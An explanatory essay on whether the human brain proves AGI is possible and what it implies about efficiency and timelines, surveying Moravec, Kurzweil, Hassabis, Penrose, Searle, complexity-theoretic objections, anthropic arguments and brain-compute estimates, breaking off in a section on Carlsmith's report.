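# The human brain as an existence proof and efficiency benchmark for artificial general intelligence

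## What do people mean when they call the brain an existence proof and a benchmark?

The human brain is a physical organ that can learn a language, prove a theorem, cook dinner and run a company. People who want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, call the brain an existence proof, meaning an example that shows something is possible by being an instance of it. They also use it as an efficiency benchmark, a standard for how much energy and data such a machine ought to need. Both uses are decades older than today's AI, and people conclude from them that AGI will come, that it will come by a certain date, and that it will go far beyond human ability. Some of these conclusions follow from the brain's existence, but others need further premises.

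### The brain in round numbers, and the units

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of what computer engineers can still learn from biology, collects the usual figures. A brain runs on about 20 watts, an estimate based on measurements of metabolism. It has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and between 100 trillion and a quadrillion synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. The average neuron fires (sends an electrical pulse) about 0.7 times a second. These figures are not equally certain, because the range for synapses spans a factor of ten, as does any estimate that multiplies by it.

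A watt is one joule of energy per second, and a joule is roughly the energy it takes to lift a small apple one metre. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, roughly as much as a one-kilowatt heater uses in half an hour.

Computing has the same distinction between an amount and a rate, with confusingly similar names. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.3. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, so a machine that runs at a trillion FLOP/s for ten seconds does ten trillion FLOP. Brains don't literally do floating-point operations, so stating a brain's speed in FLOP/s requires converting neural activity into arithmetic, and different ways of converting it give very different numbers.

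Language models, the programs behind chatbots, read and write tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. "Unhappiness", for example, might become "un", "happi" and "ness". Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, over months of processing a large part of the internet. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. Olin-Ammentorp points out that brains have no such division, since a person can use a new fact as soon as they have heard it. Anyone comparing a brain with a model therefore has to decide whether to compare the brain's energy use with the energy used in training, in inference, or in both.

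Energy efficiency is useful work per joule, so measuring it requires defining the work. Olin-Ammentorp calculates it for the brain in two ways. The first counts spoken words. People talk at about 200 words a minute, and the brain uses 1,200 joules a minute at 20 watts, which gives 6 joules per word. The second counts signals crossing synapses. Multiplying 0.7 firings a second by 100 trillion to a quadrillion synapses and dividing by 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. The first figure can be compared with a chatbot's energy use, and the second with a chip's rated efficiency. The per-word figure also includes the energy the brain uses for everything else it is doing at the time, such as seeing and keeping the body running. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this is fair because a brain cannot switch those jobs off.

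Sample efficiency, or data efficiency, is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A child who can pick out zebras after seeing two in a picture book is more sample-efficient than a program that needs a thousand labelled photographs to do as well. At a summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called the brain "far more sample-efficient" than modern AI and said it "doesn't need the entire internet to learn", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. A learner could be sample-efficient without being energy-efficient if it needed very few examples but used a great deal of energy on each.

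### Existence proofs in mathematics and in engineering

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one object with a stated property exists. The easiest way to do this is to produce one. For example, 2 is both even and prime, so an even prime number exists. Mathematicians call a proof constructive if it produces the object or gives a method for finding it. Many proofs do neither, and some writers reserve the term "existence proof" for those.

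A standard example is the proof that there are two irrational numbers *a* and *b* such that *a* to the power *b* is rational. Irrational numbers, such as √2, cannot be written as a fraction of whole numbers. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, then *a* and *b* can both be √2. If it is irrational, let *a* be √2 to the power √2 and let *b* be √2. Then *a* to the power *b* is √2 to the power (√2 × √2), which is √2 squared, or 2. One of the two pairs must work, but the proof doesn't establish which.

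The brain does not quite fit either pattern. Unlike the argument about √2, it gives us an example we can point to. But the example doesn't tell anyone how to build an equivalent, and parents produce new brains without knowing how brains form. The argument also starts from an observation, that the brain has general intelligence, rather than from axioms. Its conclusion is usually about a different object, a machine that will resemble the brain in some respects and differ in the rest.

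Engineers also use the term in this looser sense for things other than minds. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, presents the machinery of living cells as "an existence proof that some truly extraordinary physical machines are possible". The engineer Eric Drexler had long before made a similar case for machines that work with atomic precision, and Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004) called the example of cell biology his "most compelling argument". But Drexler wanted to build with cogs, gears and bearings made of hard materials such as diamond, and cells contain no such parts. Cells prove that intricate molecular machines can exist. It takes a separate argument to show that diamond gears are similar enough to cells, in the ways that matter, to do the same work.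 An inference from brains to computers needs the same kind of argument.

A second way to overread an existence proof is to treat the only known example as the only possible one. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written largely as a dialogue, Yudkowsky (2021) has an invented character, Chris Humbali, make this mistake. Humbali reasons that because the brain is the only existence proof we have, perhaps a computer could be intelligent only by simulating a brain "neurotransmitter-by-neurotransmitter", down to the chemicals that pass between cells. Yudkowsky grants that copying a particular person might require that much detail, but finds it absurd that intelligence itself would require every simulated chemical flow. He is right, at least about the existence proof, because the existence of at least one intelligent system does not show how many other kinds are possible.

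### Three claims that people run together

Someone who cites the brain in an argument about AI may be making any of these claims:

- General intelligence is physically possible.
- General intelligence is possible at this price, about 20 watts and the experience of one human life.
- More than this is possible: something could be more capable than a brain, or as capable for less.

The claim that general intelligence can run on little power implies that general intelligence is possible, but the reverse does not hold. If every feasible AGI needed its own power station, the brain would still show that general intelligence is possible. The brain is direct evidence for both claims, but it shows how much power general intelligence uses in living tissue, after a very long period of evolution, not in silicon.

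People often say that the brain is the floor and not the ceiling, meaning that physics or the theory of learning allows more than the brain achieves. The brain's existence is not direct evidence for this, because the brain can't be an example of something better than itself. The case for the claim has to rest on physics, on learning theory, or on a comparison of neurons with electronic parts.

Different conclusions about AI depend on different claims about the brain. The prediction that AGI will arrive some day requires that general intelligence is physically possible and that people keep trying to build it. Predicting when it will arrive requires much more. Some forecasters expect AGI around the time computers match the brain's processing speed. Others use a lifetime anchor, which takes the computation a brain does from birth to adulthood as an estimate of what it takes to train an equally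 capable AI. Both methods work only if engineers know how to use that much computation about as well as evolution did. The brain's efficiency is also the basis for the view that present AI is wasteful and that much better chips or learning methods must be possible. Predictions of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, depend on the claim that intelligence can go well beyond the human level.

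An objection can therefore refute one conclusion without refuting the others. For example, if someone showed that silicon could never run a mind on 20 watts, AGI on silicon could not match the brain's efficiency, but it could still be possible with more power.

### The claims in use, from Moravec to Hassabis

The roboticist Hans Moravec made all three claims in a single essay. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976) argued that if evolution has produced a thing, then designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". The next sentence says that there is "presumably" a way to build the functional equivalent of a human being that is "vastly smaller and more efficient". Moravec only presumes this step from possibility to headroom. For the benchmark, the essay estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times too slow to match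 the human nervous system, a gap Moravec thought could close in ten years. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), his figure for the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, and he came to expect a personal computer of that power only by about 2030.

Moravec considered the human brain one of several examples, because intelligence seemed to have evolved more than once. It arose in octopuses and squid separately from vertebrates, and in birds through parts of the brain that he believed mammals lacked. None of these animals has the full range of human abilities, so they are evidence only about intelligence in a weaker sense than AGI. Still, they give us a reason to doubt that intelligence needed one particular lucky design.

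His favourite comparison was flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first successes aircraft had far surpassed them. The comparison fits the claim about possibility but fits the claim about headroom less well, because studying birds could not have shown that aircraft would outdo them. People learned that by building aircraft. "Surpassed" also depends on the job. Olin-Ammentorp observes that airliners carry hundreds of people across the Pacific, but that until drones arrived no aircraft could replace the carrier pigeon for delivering one small parcel.

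In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) proposed using the brain as a blueprint. Engineers could probe its circuits and "copy a proven design". If that worked, the existence proof would become something close to a constructive proof, because the brain would also show how to build intelligence. Kurzweil did not think fast hardware would be enough. He thought its organization mattered at least as much and that the system would still have to learn. His later essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* repeats the plan to copy the brain and adds that a computer that reaches human level will "necessarily soar past it". The reasons it gives are advantages of computers, namely that machines can pass a learned skill to one another in seconds and that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons.

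Yudkowsky is more careful than either about what the existence proof establishes. The dialogue opens in an imagined 1988, where a character called Eliezer tells Moravec that AGI "must be solvable in principle because human brains solve it". He concludes from this, and from slow but continuing progress, that AGI's eventual arrival is a good bet, though not a logical necessity. He declines to predict a date, noting that people foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. He is nonetheless confident that a builder who really understood the problem could make a mind at least as powerful as a human one with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use. Part of his case is that a neuron can perform at most a few hundred sequential steps per second, while a chip can perform billions. This argument and the argument for possibility rest on different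 evidence, so one can accept the latter and reject the former.

Hassabis uses the existence proof differently, to define the goal. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind because, he says, the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far" of general intelligence. He repeats the point in *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on Why AGI is Bigger than the Industrial Revolution*, an interview the podcast 20VC released on 7 April 2026, where he calls the brain "the bar for what AGI should be", according to the unofficial transcript at Versolexis.

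The existence proof supports only part of this. It is a good reason not to set the bar higher than the brain, because there is no known example above that level. But it gives no reason to reject a lower bar, since if the whole range of human abilities is possible, so is any part of it. Hassabis argues separately against a lower bar, saying that nobody will know for sure that a system is fully general until it matches everything the brain's architecture is known to do.

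Hassabis's "everything" includes the work of history's great artists, scientists and philosophers. He suggests testing whether a system with no knowledge from after 1910 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most people would fail that test, though their brains run on the same 20 watts. The bar for ability therefore comes from the best work of many brains, which could draw on each other's books and tools, while the usual figures for energy and data describe one brain in one lifetime. A machine that met Hassabis's bar with one brain's energy and data would do something no single brain has done.

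## Does the brain prove that a machine could have general intelligence?

The most modest claim people base on the brain is that a machine with general intelligence is physically possible. The argument for it is short:

1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. A physical system, the brain, produces that intelligence.
3. Whatever that physical system does, an artefact (something people make) could also do.
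4. So an artefact could have general intelligence, and AGI is possible.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its three premises, and critics have attacked all three. Some of the best-known objections apply only to the stronger claim that a program on a digital computer could have general intelligence. Even if they succeeded, they would not refute the weaker claim that some machine could.

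### Do humans have general intelligence?

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks humans don't have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He gives the example of chess, where playing well requires searching a huge tree of moves and replies. Human memory is too small to hold much of it, so machines beat us easily. LeCun concludes that human intelligence is highly specialised and that "general intelligence" is a misleading name for human-level intelligence.

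Hassabis answered on the social network X in December 2025 that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal intelligence would do well at every possible problem. Hassabis concedes that no finite system can do this, citing the no-free-lunch theorem. Under that theorem, no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A general intelligence only has to cope with a very wide range of problems. As evidence that people do, Hassabis points out that they invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

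He also argues on theoretical grounds that brains are approximate Turing machines and could therefore learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by fixed rules, and with the right program it can carry out any computation that any other computer can. A laptop is an approximate Turing machine in the same sense, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. A machine that can compute something when given the program can't necessarily learn to do it from experience, and the learning may take more time and data than anyone will ever have.

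The historical evidence is enough without the theory. LeCun objects mostly to the word "general", which the premise doesn't need. If AGI means a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities, the premise need only be that people have those abilities, which LeCun does not dispute. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restates an argument about superintelligence in terms of specific capacities, such as skill at programming, without assuming that there is any such thing as intelligence.

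The reworded premise supports a weaker conclusion. If human abilities are a patchwork that happened to suit our ancestors, the brain is not evidence that one system could be good at everything. A machine could match the full range of human abilities and still be very bad at the kinds of problems that people are very bad at.

### Does a physical system produce it?

Most of the evidence for this premise comes from neuroscience, which shows that interfering with the brain interferes with intelligence, often in very specific ways. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. Molaison could still hold a conversation afterwards, but he could not form a lasting memory of it. A general anaesthetic stops conscious thought, and a small electric current applied to certain parts of the cortex can stop a patient mid-sentence.

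Some brain injuries make people forget the names of animals but leave the rest of their memory largely intact. This counts against the idea that the brain only receives intelligence from elsewhere, as a radio receives a programme. Damage to a radio produces noise or silence, but it doesn't remove one category of words from a newsreader's vocabulary. The comparison holds only if the supposed broadcast depends on the receiver for nearly everything that makes it intelligent.

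Dualists hold that some aspects of the mind are not physical. Most of their disagreement with physicalists, who hold that the mind is entirely physical, doesn't affect this argument. A dualist who thinks that consciousness accompanies brain activity without altering it can agree that the brain physically produces everything a person says and does. Only the view that something nonphysical also acts on the brain and changes behaviour, as Descartes believed, would undermine the premise. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, finds little evidence for this form but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. He adds that engineers might be able to emulate or create the nonphysical part too, though this is not obvious.

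If Descartes's kind of dualism were true, some neurons in the brain would have to fire when physical influences alone would not have made them fire. Neuroscientists could in principle look for such cases. No experiment has established one, but none has followed a whole human brain closely enough to rule them out.

### Penrose, Hameroff and physics that no computer could follow

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that it is a computer. His argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent set of formal rules that can express arithmetic and that a machine can check, there is a true statement the rules cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so the mathematician's mind cannot consist of those rules. Penrose developed Lucas's argument and concluded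 that human understanding involves something no algorithm can reproduce.

The usual reply is that the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by first knowing that the rules are consistent. That may be easy to know for a simple textbook system. But the rules that govern a human brain would be enormously long, and nobody has written them down, so there is no reason to think that anyone could know they are consistent. Mathematicians also sometimes contradict themselves, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent rules. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to think that human mathematicians do anything an algorithm couldn't.

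Penrose also needed a place in the brain where non-computable physics could happen. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), quantum states spread across many microtubules and then collapse together, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness. *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) reviews the theory two decades after they first proposed it.

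Most critics object to the theory's biology. The theory requires fragile quantum states, and the brain is warm and wet. According to The Debrief, the physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2000 that such states would fall apart far too quickly inside neurons. A conference abstract, *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, focuses on tubulin, the protein in the tubes, which would have to switch coherently and quickly between two shapes. Other evidence counts against the theory's physics. According to Physics World, research based on an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy concluded that Orch OR is "highly implausible" if it relies on the simplest theory of how gravity causes collapse. Orch OR remains possible under more complicated theories of collapse.

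The theory has some support too. New Scientist (2024) reports tentative evidence that fragile quantum states can last in the brain and that anaesthetics affect them. The article treats Orch OR as a series of separate proposals, and that separation matters for AI because quantum effects in neurons would not, by themselves, make the brain impossible to simulate on a computer. An ordinary computer can simulate ordinary quantum mechanics, though often extremely slowly, and a quantum computer should do it much faster. Only Penrose's further proposal, that the collapse of quantum states follows a law no algorithm can reproduce, would make the brain non-computable, and experiments on how long quantum states last in microtubules don't test that proposal.

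Even if Penrose is right, an engineer could build a machine that used the same physics, as Chalmers points out, because an AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer. Penrose's theory therefore casts doubt on whether a digital computer could be intelligent, but not on whether some artefact could.

### Could an artefact do the same?

If engineers learned to assemble living cells one at a time, they could build an object physically just like an adult's brain, with a body to match. Anyone who denied that this object could do what the original does would have to believe that an object's history gives it abilities beyond those that come from its physical make-up. Very few people believe this, and it is hard to reconcile with the premise that the brain works physically. For brain-like objects, then, the third premise follows almost directly from the second.

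But AI companies write programs for silicon chips rather than assembling brains from cells. Unless a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligence, the brain doesn't show that this approach could work. People who argue that a computer can do so appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. This is a much stronger claim than the one Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s, that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could work out by following rules with pencil and paper.

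The physical thesis is a claim about nature, so mathematicians cannot prove it, and a discovery in physics could refute it. Penrose's law of collapse would do so if it were correct. Known physics seems to fit the thesis, since physicists routinely compute approximate solutions to their equations and know of no process in the brain that would make this impossible. The argument about AI also needs less than the full thesis. For example, a non-computable process in black holes would not matter to a program that imitates neurons.

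Digital computers round their numbers, while the voltages in a neuron vary continuously. Small rounding errors can grow, so a simulation of your brain would soon behave differently from you. But the simulation only has to match your abilities, not predict what you'll say next. Heat constantly jostles the molecules in real neurons and people go on thinking, so their abilities can't depend on the hundredth decimal place of a voltage.

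Chalmers turns these ideas into his emulation argument. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws, and that before long we will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. If we emulate it, he argues, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. He concludes that there will be such AI before long, unless disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

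Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries. Even so, his premise that we will have the capacity to simulate the brain is a forecast, and it is weaker than the rest of his argument. The physical Church–Turing thesis implies that a computer could simulate the brain, but the claim that people will learn to do it rests on the steady progress of science and the absence of any visible limit to that progress. The thesis also sets no limit on the time or computing power a simulation would need, so it is consistent with a simulation that takes a million years to produce one short reply.

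Some critics think that computers, however fast, cannot hold all the knowledge that human intelligence involves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a related objection in a new book, *Turing's Mistake*. TechNews' *圖靈假設一開始就錯了？* (2026) reports that the book disputes a key assumption Turing made in 1950. According to בליזובסקי's *האם בינה מלאכותית ברמה אנושית תישאר מחוץ להישג יד?* (2026), Denning holds that human intelligence includes bodily, social and cultural knowledge that no computer can fully represent.

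Much of this knowledge is tacit. A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. Tacit knowledge was a serious problem for programmers who tried to write down everything a machine should know, but it is less of a problem for neural networks, which learn skills from examples without anyone having to state the rules. If a cyclist's skill lies in the connections between neurons, a simulation of those connections would include it. Chalmers answers Dreyfus similarly, arguing that a brain that follows no symbolic rules may still be a mechanical system that engineers could imitate.

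Denning does have a point about bodies and cultures. Every brain known to have become intelligent had a body and spent years among people who communicated with it. A machine may need some equivalent, which could mean that AGI would take more work to build, but not that it is impossible.

### Would a simulated mind be a mind?

John Searle objected in 1980 that simulating a mind is not the same as having one, just as a computer model of a storm gets nobody wet. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out other characters that are excellent answers. Searle argued that he would understand none of the exchange, and that a computer running the same rules would understand no more than he does.

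Philosophers still disagree about this. One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do it all in his head and still not understand a word. Chalmers thinks that a system that duplicated the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important inner aspects of a mind. Nobody knows of an experiment that would settle the matter, because both sides expect the room to give the same answers.

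That is also why the objection bears on understanding more than on performance. Searle stipulates that the answers are excellent. A simulated accountant adds up real bills, even though a simulated storm makes no real rain, because an accountant's product is information. The program could also cook a real dinner if it were connected to a robot. If AGI is defined by what a machine can do, Searle gives no reason to think a computer could not achieve it. Chalmers likewise defines intelligence for his argument entirely by behaviour, and remarks that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

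Searle's view matters more if the question is whether a program could suffer, or could mean what it says. He held that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think, but he denied that running a program is enough to provide those powers. His position is therefore compatible with all the premises of the argument, even if "general intelligence" includes understanding, as long as the artefact is more than a program.

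### From possible to findable

Something can be possible in principle and still be out of reach. Some sequence of digits opens any given safe, but knowing this does not help much if the sequence is a thousand digits long. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue that AGI is out of reach in this way, quoting the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line "possible in principle bakes no bread". They grant that human cognition is a form of computation, but say they have proved that producing human-like cognition by learning from data is intractable.

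Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. If each extra bit of input doubles the work instead, a 300-bit input takes about 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so faster computers barely help.

The theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes of a situation *s* paired with something a human might do in it. From these she has to find a program, no longer than a given limit, that behaves in a human-like way. The bar is very low. If *B* is the set of all possible behaviours and *B*ₛ the set of those a human might show in situation *s*, the program *A* has to satisfy

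Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one over a fixed power of *n*. If there are eight possible behaviours and humans might show two of them, random choice succeeds a quarter of the time, and the program has to do slightly better. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt. Her data are free of errors, she can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist.

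van Rooij and colleagues show that she would still fail, by connecting her task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here one draws examples of an input and a yes-or-no answer, with a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts every answer correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, given the standard assumption that the problems computer scientists call NP-hard have no efficient solution.

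Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program did better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, and if the programs from many runs all failed to, almost certainly none exists. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara ruled out, so Dr. Ingenia cannot have such a method. The paper concludes that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may impress people but will not be anything like a human mind.

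Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a weakness in the proof. The task is defined with examples that come from people, but the proof allows examples that follow any pattern a computer could efficiently generate. It therefore establishes that no method can efficiently learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew, but not that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns.

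To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "human-like behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no machine can learn to label these photographs, although machines learned to do so years ago. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules. A learner whose inductive bias (what it assumes before it sees any data) suits that structure may do well even though it would fail on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to deal with learners whose biases fit that behaviour. He does not claim to have shown the opposite. Good biases for AGI might not exist,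 or people might never find them, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, and the low bar makes the paper's conclusion even harder to accept. A chatbot that answers in relevant, grammatical sentences already does far better than one that picks strings of letters at random. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that human-likeness disappears under rigorous testing, but a program can differ from people in the many ways such tests reveal and still beat chance by a wide margin. A machine can also be capable without being human-like. One that proved theorems by methods no mathematician would use might fail Dr. Ingenia's test and still count towards AGI.

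Every child learns to behave like a human from limited experience, so at least one kind of learner has biases suited to doing so. The brain proves that such a learner can exist, but evolution had to find it first, partly through the genome, which raises the question of how hard that search was.

### Why our own existence says little about the odds

Chalmers shares Moravec's view that engineers should be able to match what evolution produced, and adds that evolution did it without foresight. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this argument tacitly assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce. In one of their two scenarios, there is a smooth path from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰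 planets with life does.

Whether intelligence was likely or unlikely to evolve, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect. We would find that intelligence had evolved here whatever the odds were, so we can't infer the odds from that, just as we couldn't infer the odds of winning a lottery by interviewing only winners.

Whether we can learn anything from our existence depends on how a dispute about probability is resolved. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a thought experiment in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to work out how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

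Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a one-in-a-hundred chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is now 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number cancels that effect, so heads and tails are equally likely.

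The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under SSA, the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is no evidence either way, because every evolved civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Under SIA, the same fact makes easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more probable relative to hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce about that many times more observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore go on believing that intelligence is not so hard to evolve even if the biological evidence were a trillion trillion to one against it. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people would object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence.

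Anyone unwilling to rely on SIA needs evidence that the selection effect doesn't guarantee. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they need not find that anything similar evolved elsewhere. Moravec's octopuses are such evidence. They can remember things and use tools, though their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Elephants also became clever separately. So getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal is probably not extremely hard. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so evolving neurons may have taken unusual luck, and so may getting from clever animals to humans.

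The timing of human evolution also suggests that intelligence probably required only a few hard steps, meaning steps that would each normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If *n* such steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is roughly proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with perhaps 1.1 billion years left. Among planets where all the steps happen in time, the share that finish this early is 0.8 to the power *n*, which is 21% for seven steps and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step came in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

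This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the dates. The physicist Brandon Carter used the same dates to argue that intelligence is probably rare, since it would be a coincidence if evolution typically took about as long as a star like the Sun lasts. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve, at least once nervous systems existed.

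AI research provides evidence without this selection effect, because we would still have been here to notice if neural networks had never learned to recognise a face or write a paragraph. Their success at these tasks is a better guide to how hard the remaining engineering is than evolution's one success, though it is weaker evidence about whether machines can match the full range of human abilities.

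### What each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | What it requires | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some artefact could have the full range of human cognitive abilities | The brain produces those abilities physically | Neuroscience |
| A program on a digital computer could have them | A computer can also reproduce the brain processes that matter | Physics and computer science |
| Such a program would understand what it was doing | Running the right program is also enough for a mind | Philosophy |
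| People can find a workable design | The search is also within human means | Computer science, evolutionary biology and the record of AI research |

Physicalism is enough to conclude that an artefact could have general intelligence, and that conclusion is about as secure as any in this subject. Someone could accept it while agreeing with Penrose about physics, Searle about understanding and LeCun about the word "general". The conclusion that a digital computer could have general intelligence also requires the brain's physics to be computable. This second conclusion is very probably true, since the only serious proposal for non-computable physics in the brain has little evidence behind it, but the brain's existence alone does not establish it. Even if such a program is possible in principle, it might need more memory or time than any real computer could provide.

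## Can the brain's computing power tell forecasters when AI will match it?

A brain fits inside a skull and can answer a question within a second or two, so whatever it computes can't need unlimited memory or time. Forecasters have tried to use this to predict when AI will match people. They estimate how many arithmetic operations per second the brain's activity is equivalent to, then use the rate at which computers are improving to project the year they will reach that speed. Computers have improved at a fairly predictable rate, so most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate for the brain and from the assumption that AI will match people once computers reach it.

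Estimates of the brain's computing power vary so widely that people write them as powers of ten. An estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a hundred times as high as one of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood its function unusually well. The retina processes an image and sends the results to the rest of the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that it detected edges and movement, which robots could already do. A robot's vision program took about a hundred instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. He then multiplied this by how much bigger the brain is than the retina.

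How much bigger the brain is than the retina depends on the measure used. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, considers mass, volume, energy use and the numbers of neurons and synapses, and gets multipliers from a thousand to a million. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

In 1988 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Moravec's hardware forecast was off by only two years, but human-level AI did not arrive with the hardware.

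Moravec probably also underestimated the retina, which can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to changes in lighting. Carlsmith notes that recent neural networks that predict the retina's output seem to use 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Scaling up from them would imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. But Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers, and the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may be a poor guide to the rest.

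### Carlsmith's count of synapses

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funds work on the risks of AI and wanted to know when AI would be able to do what people do. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, investigated the question for the foundation. His full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), tries four methods of estimating the answer. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's parts closely enough to perform the same tasks.

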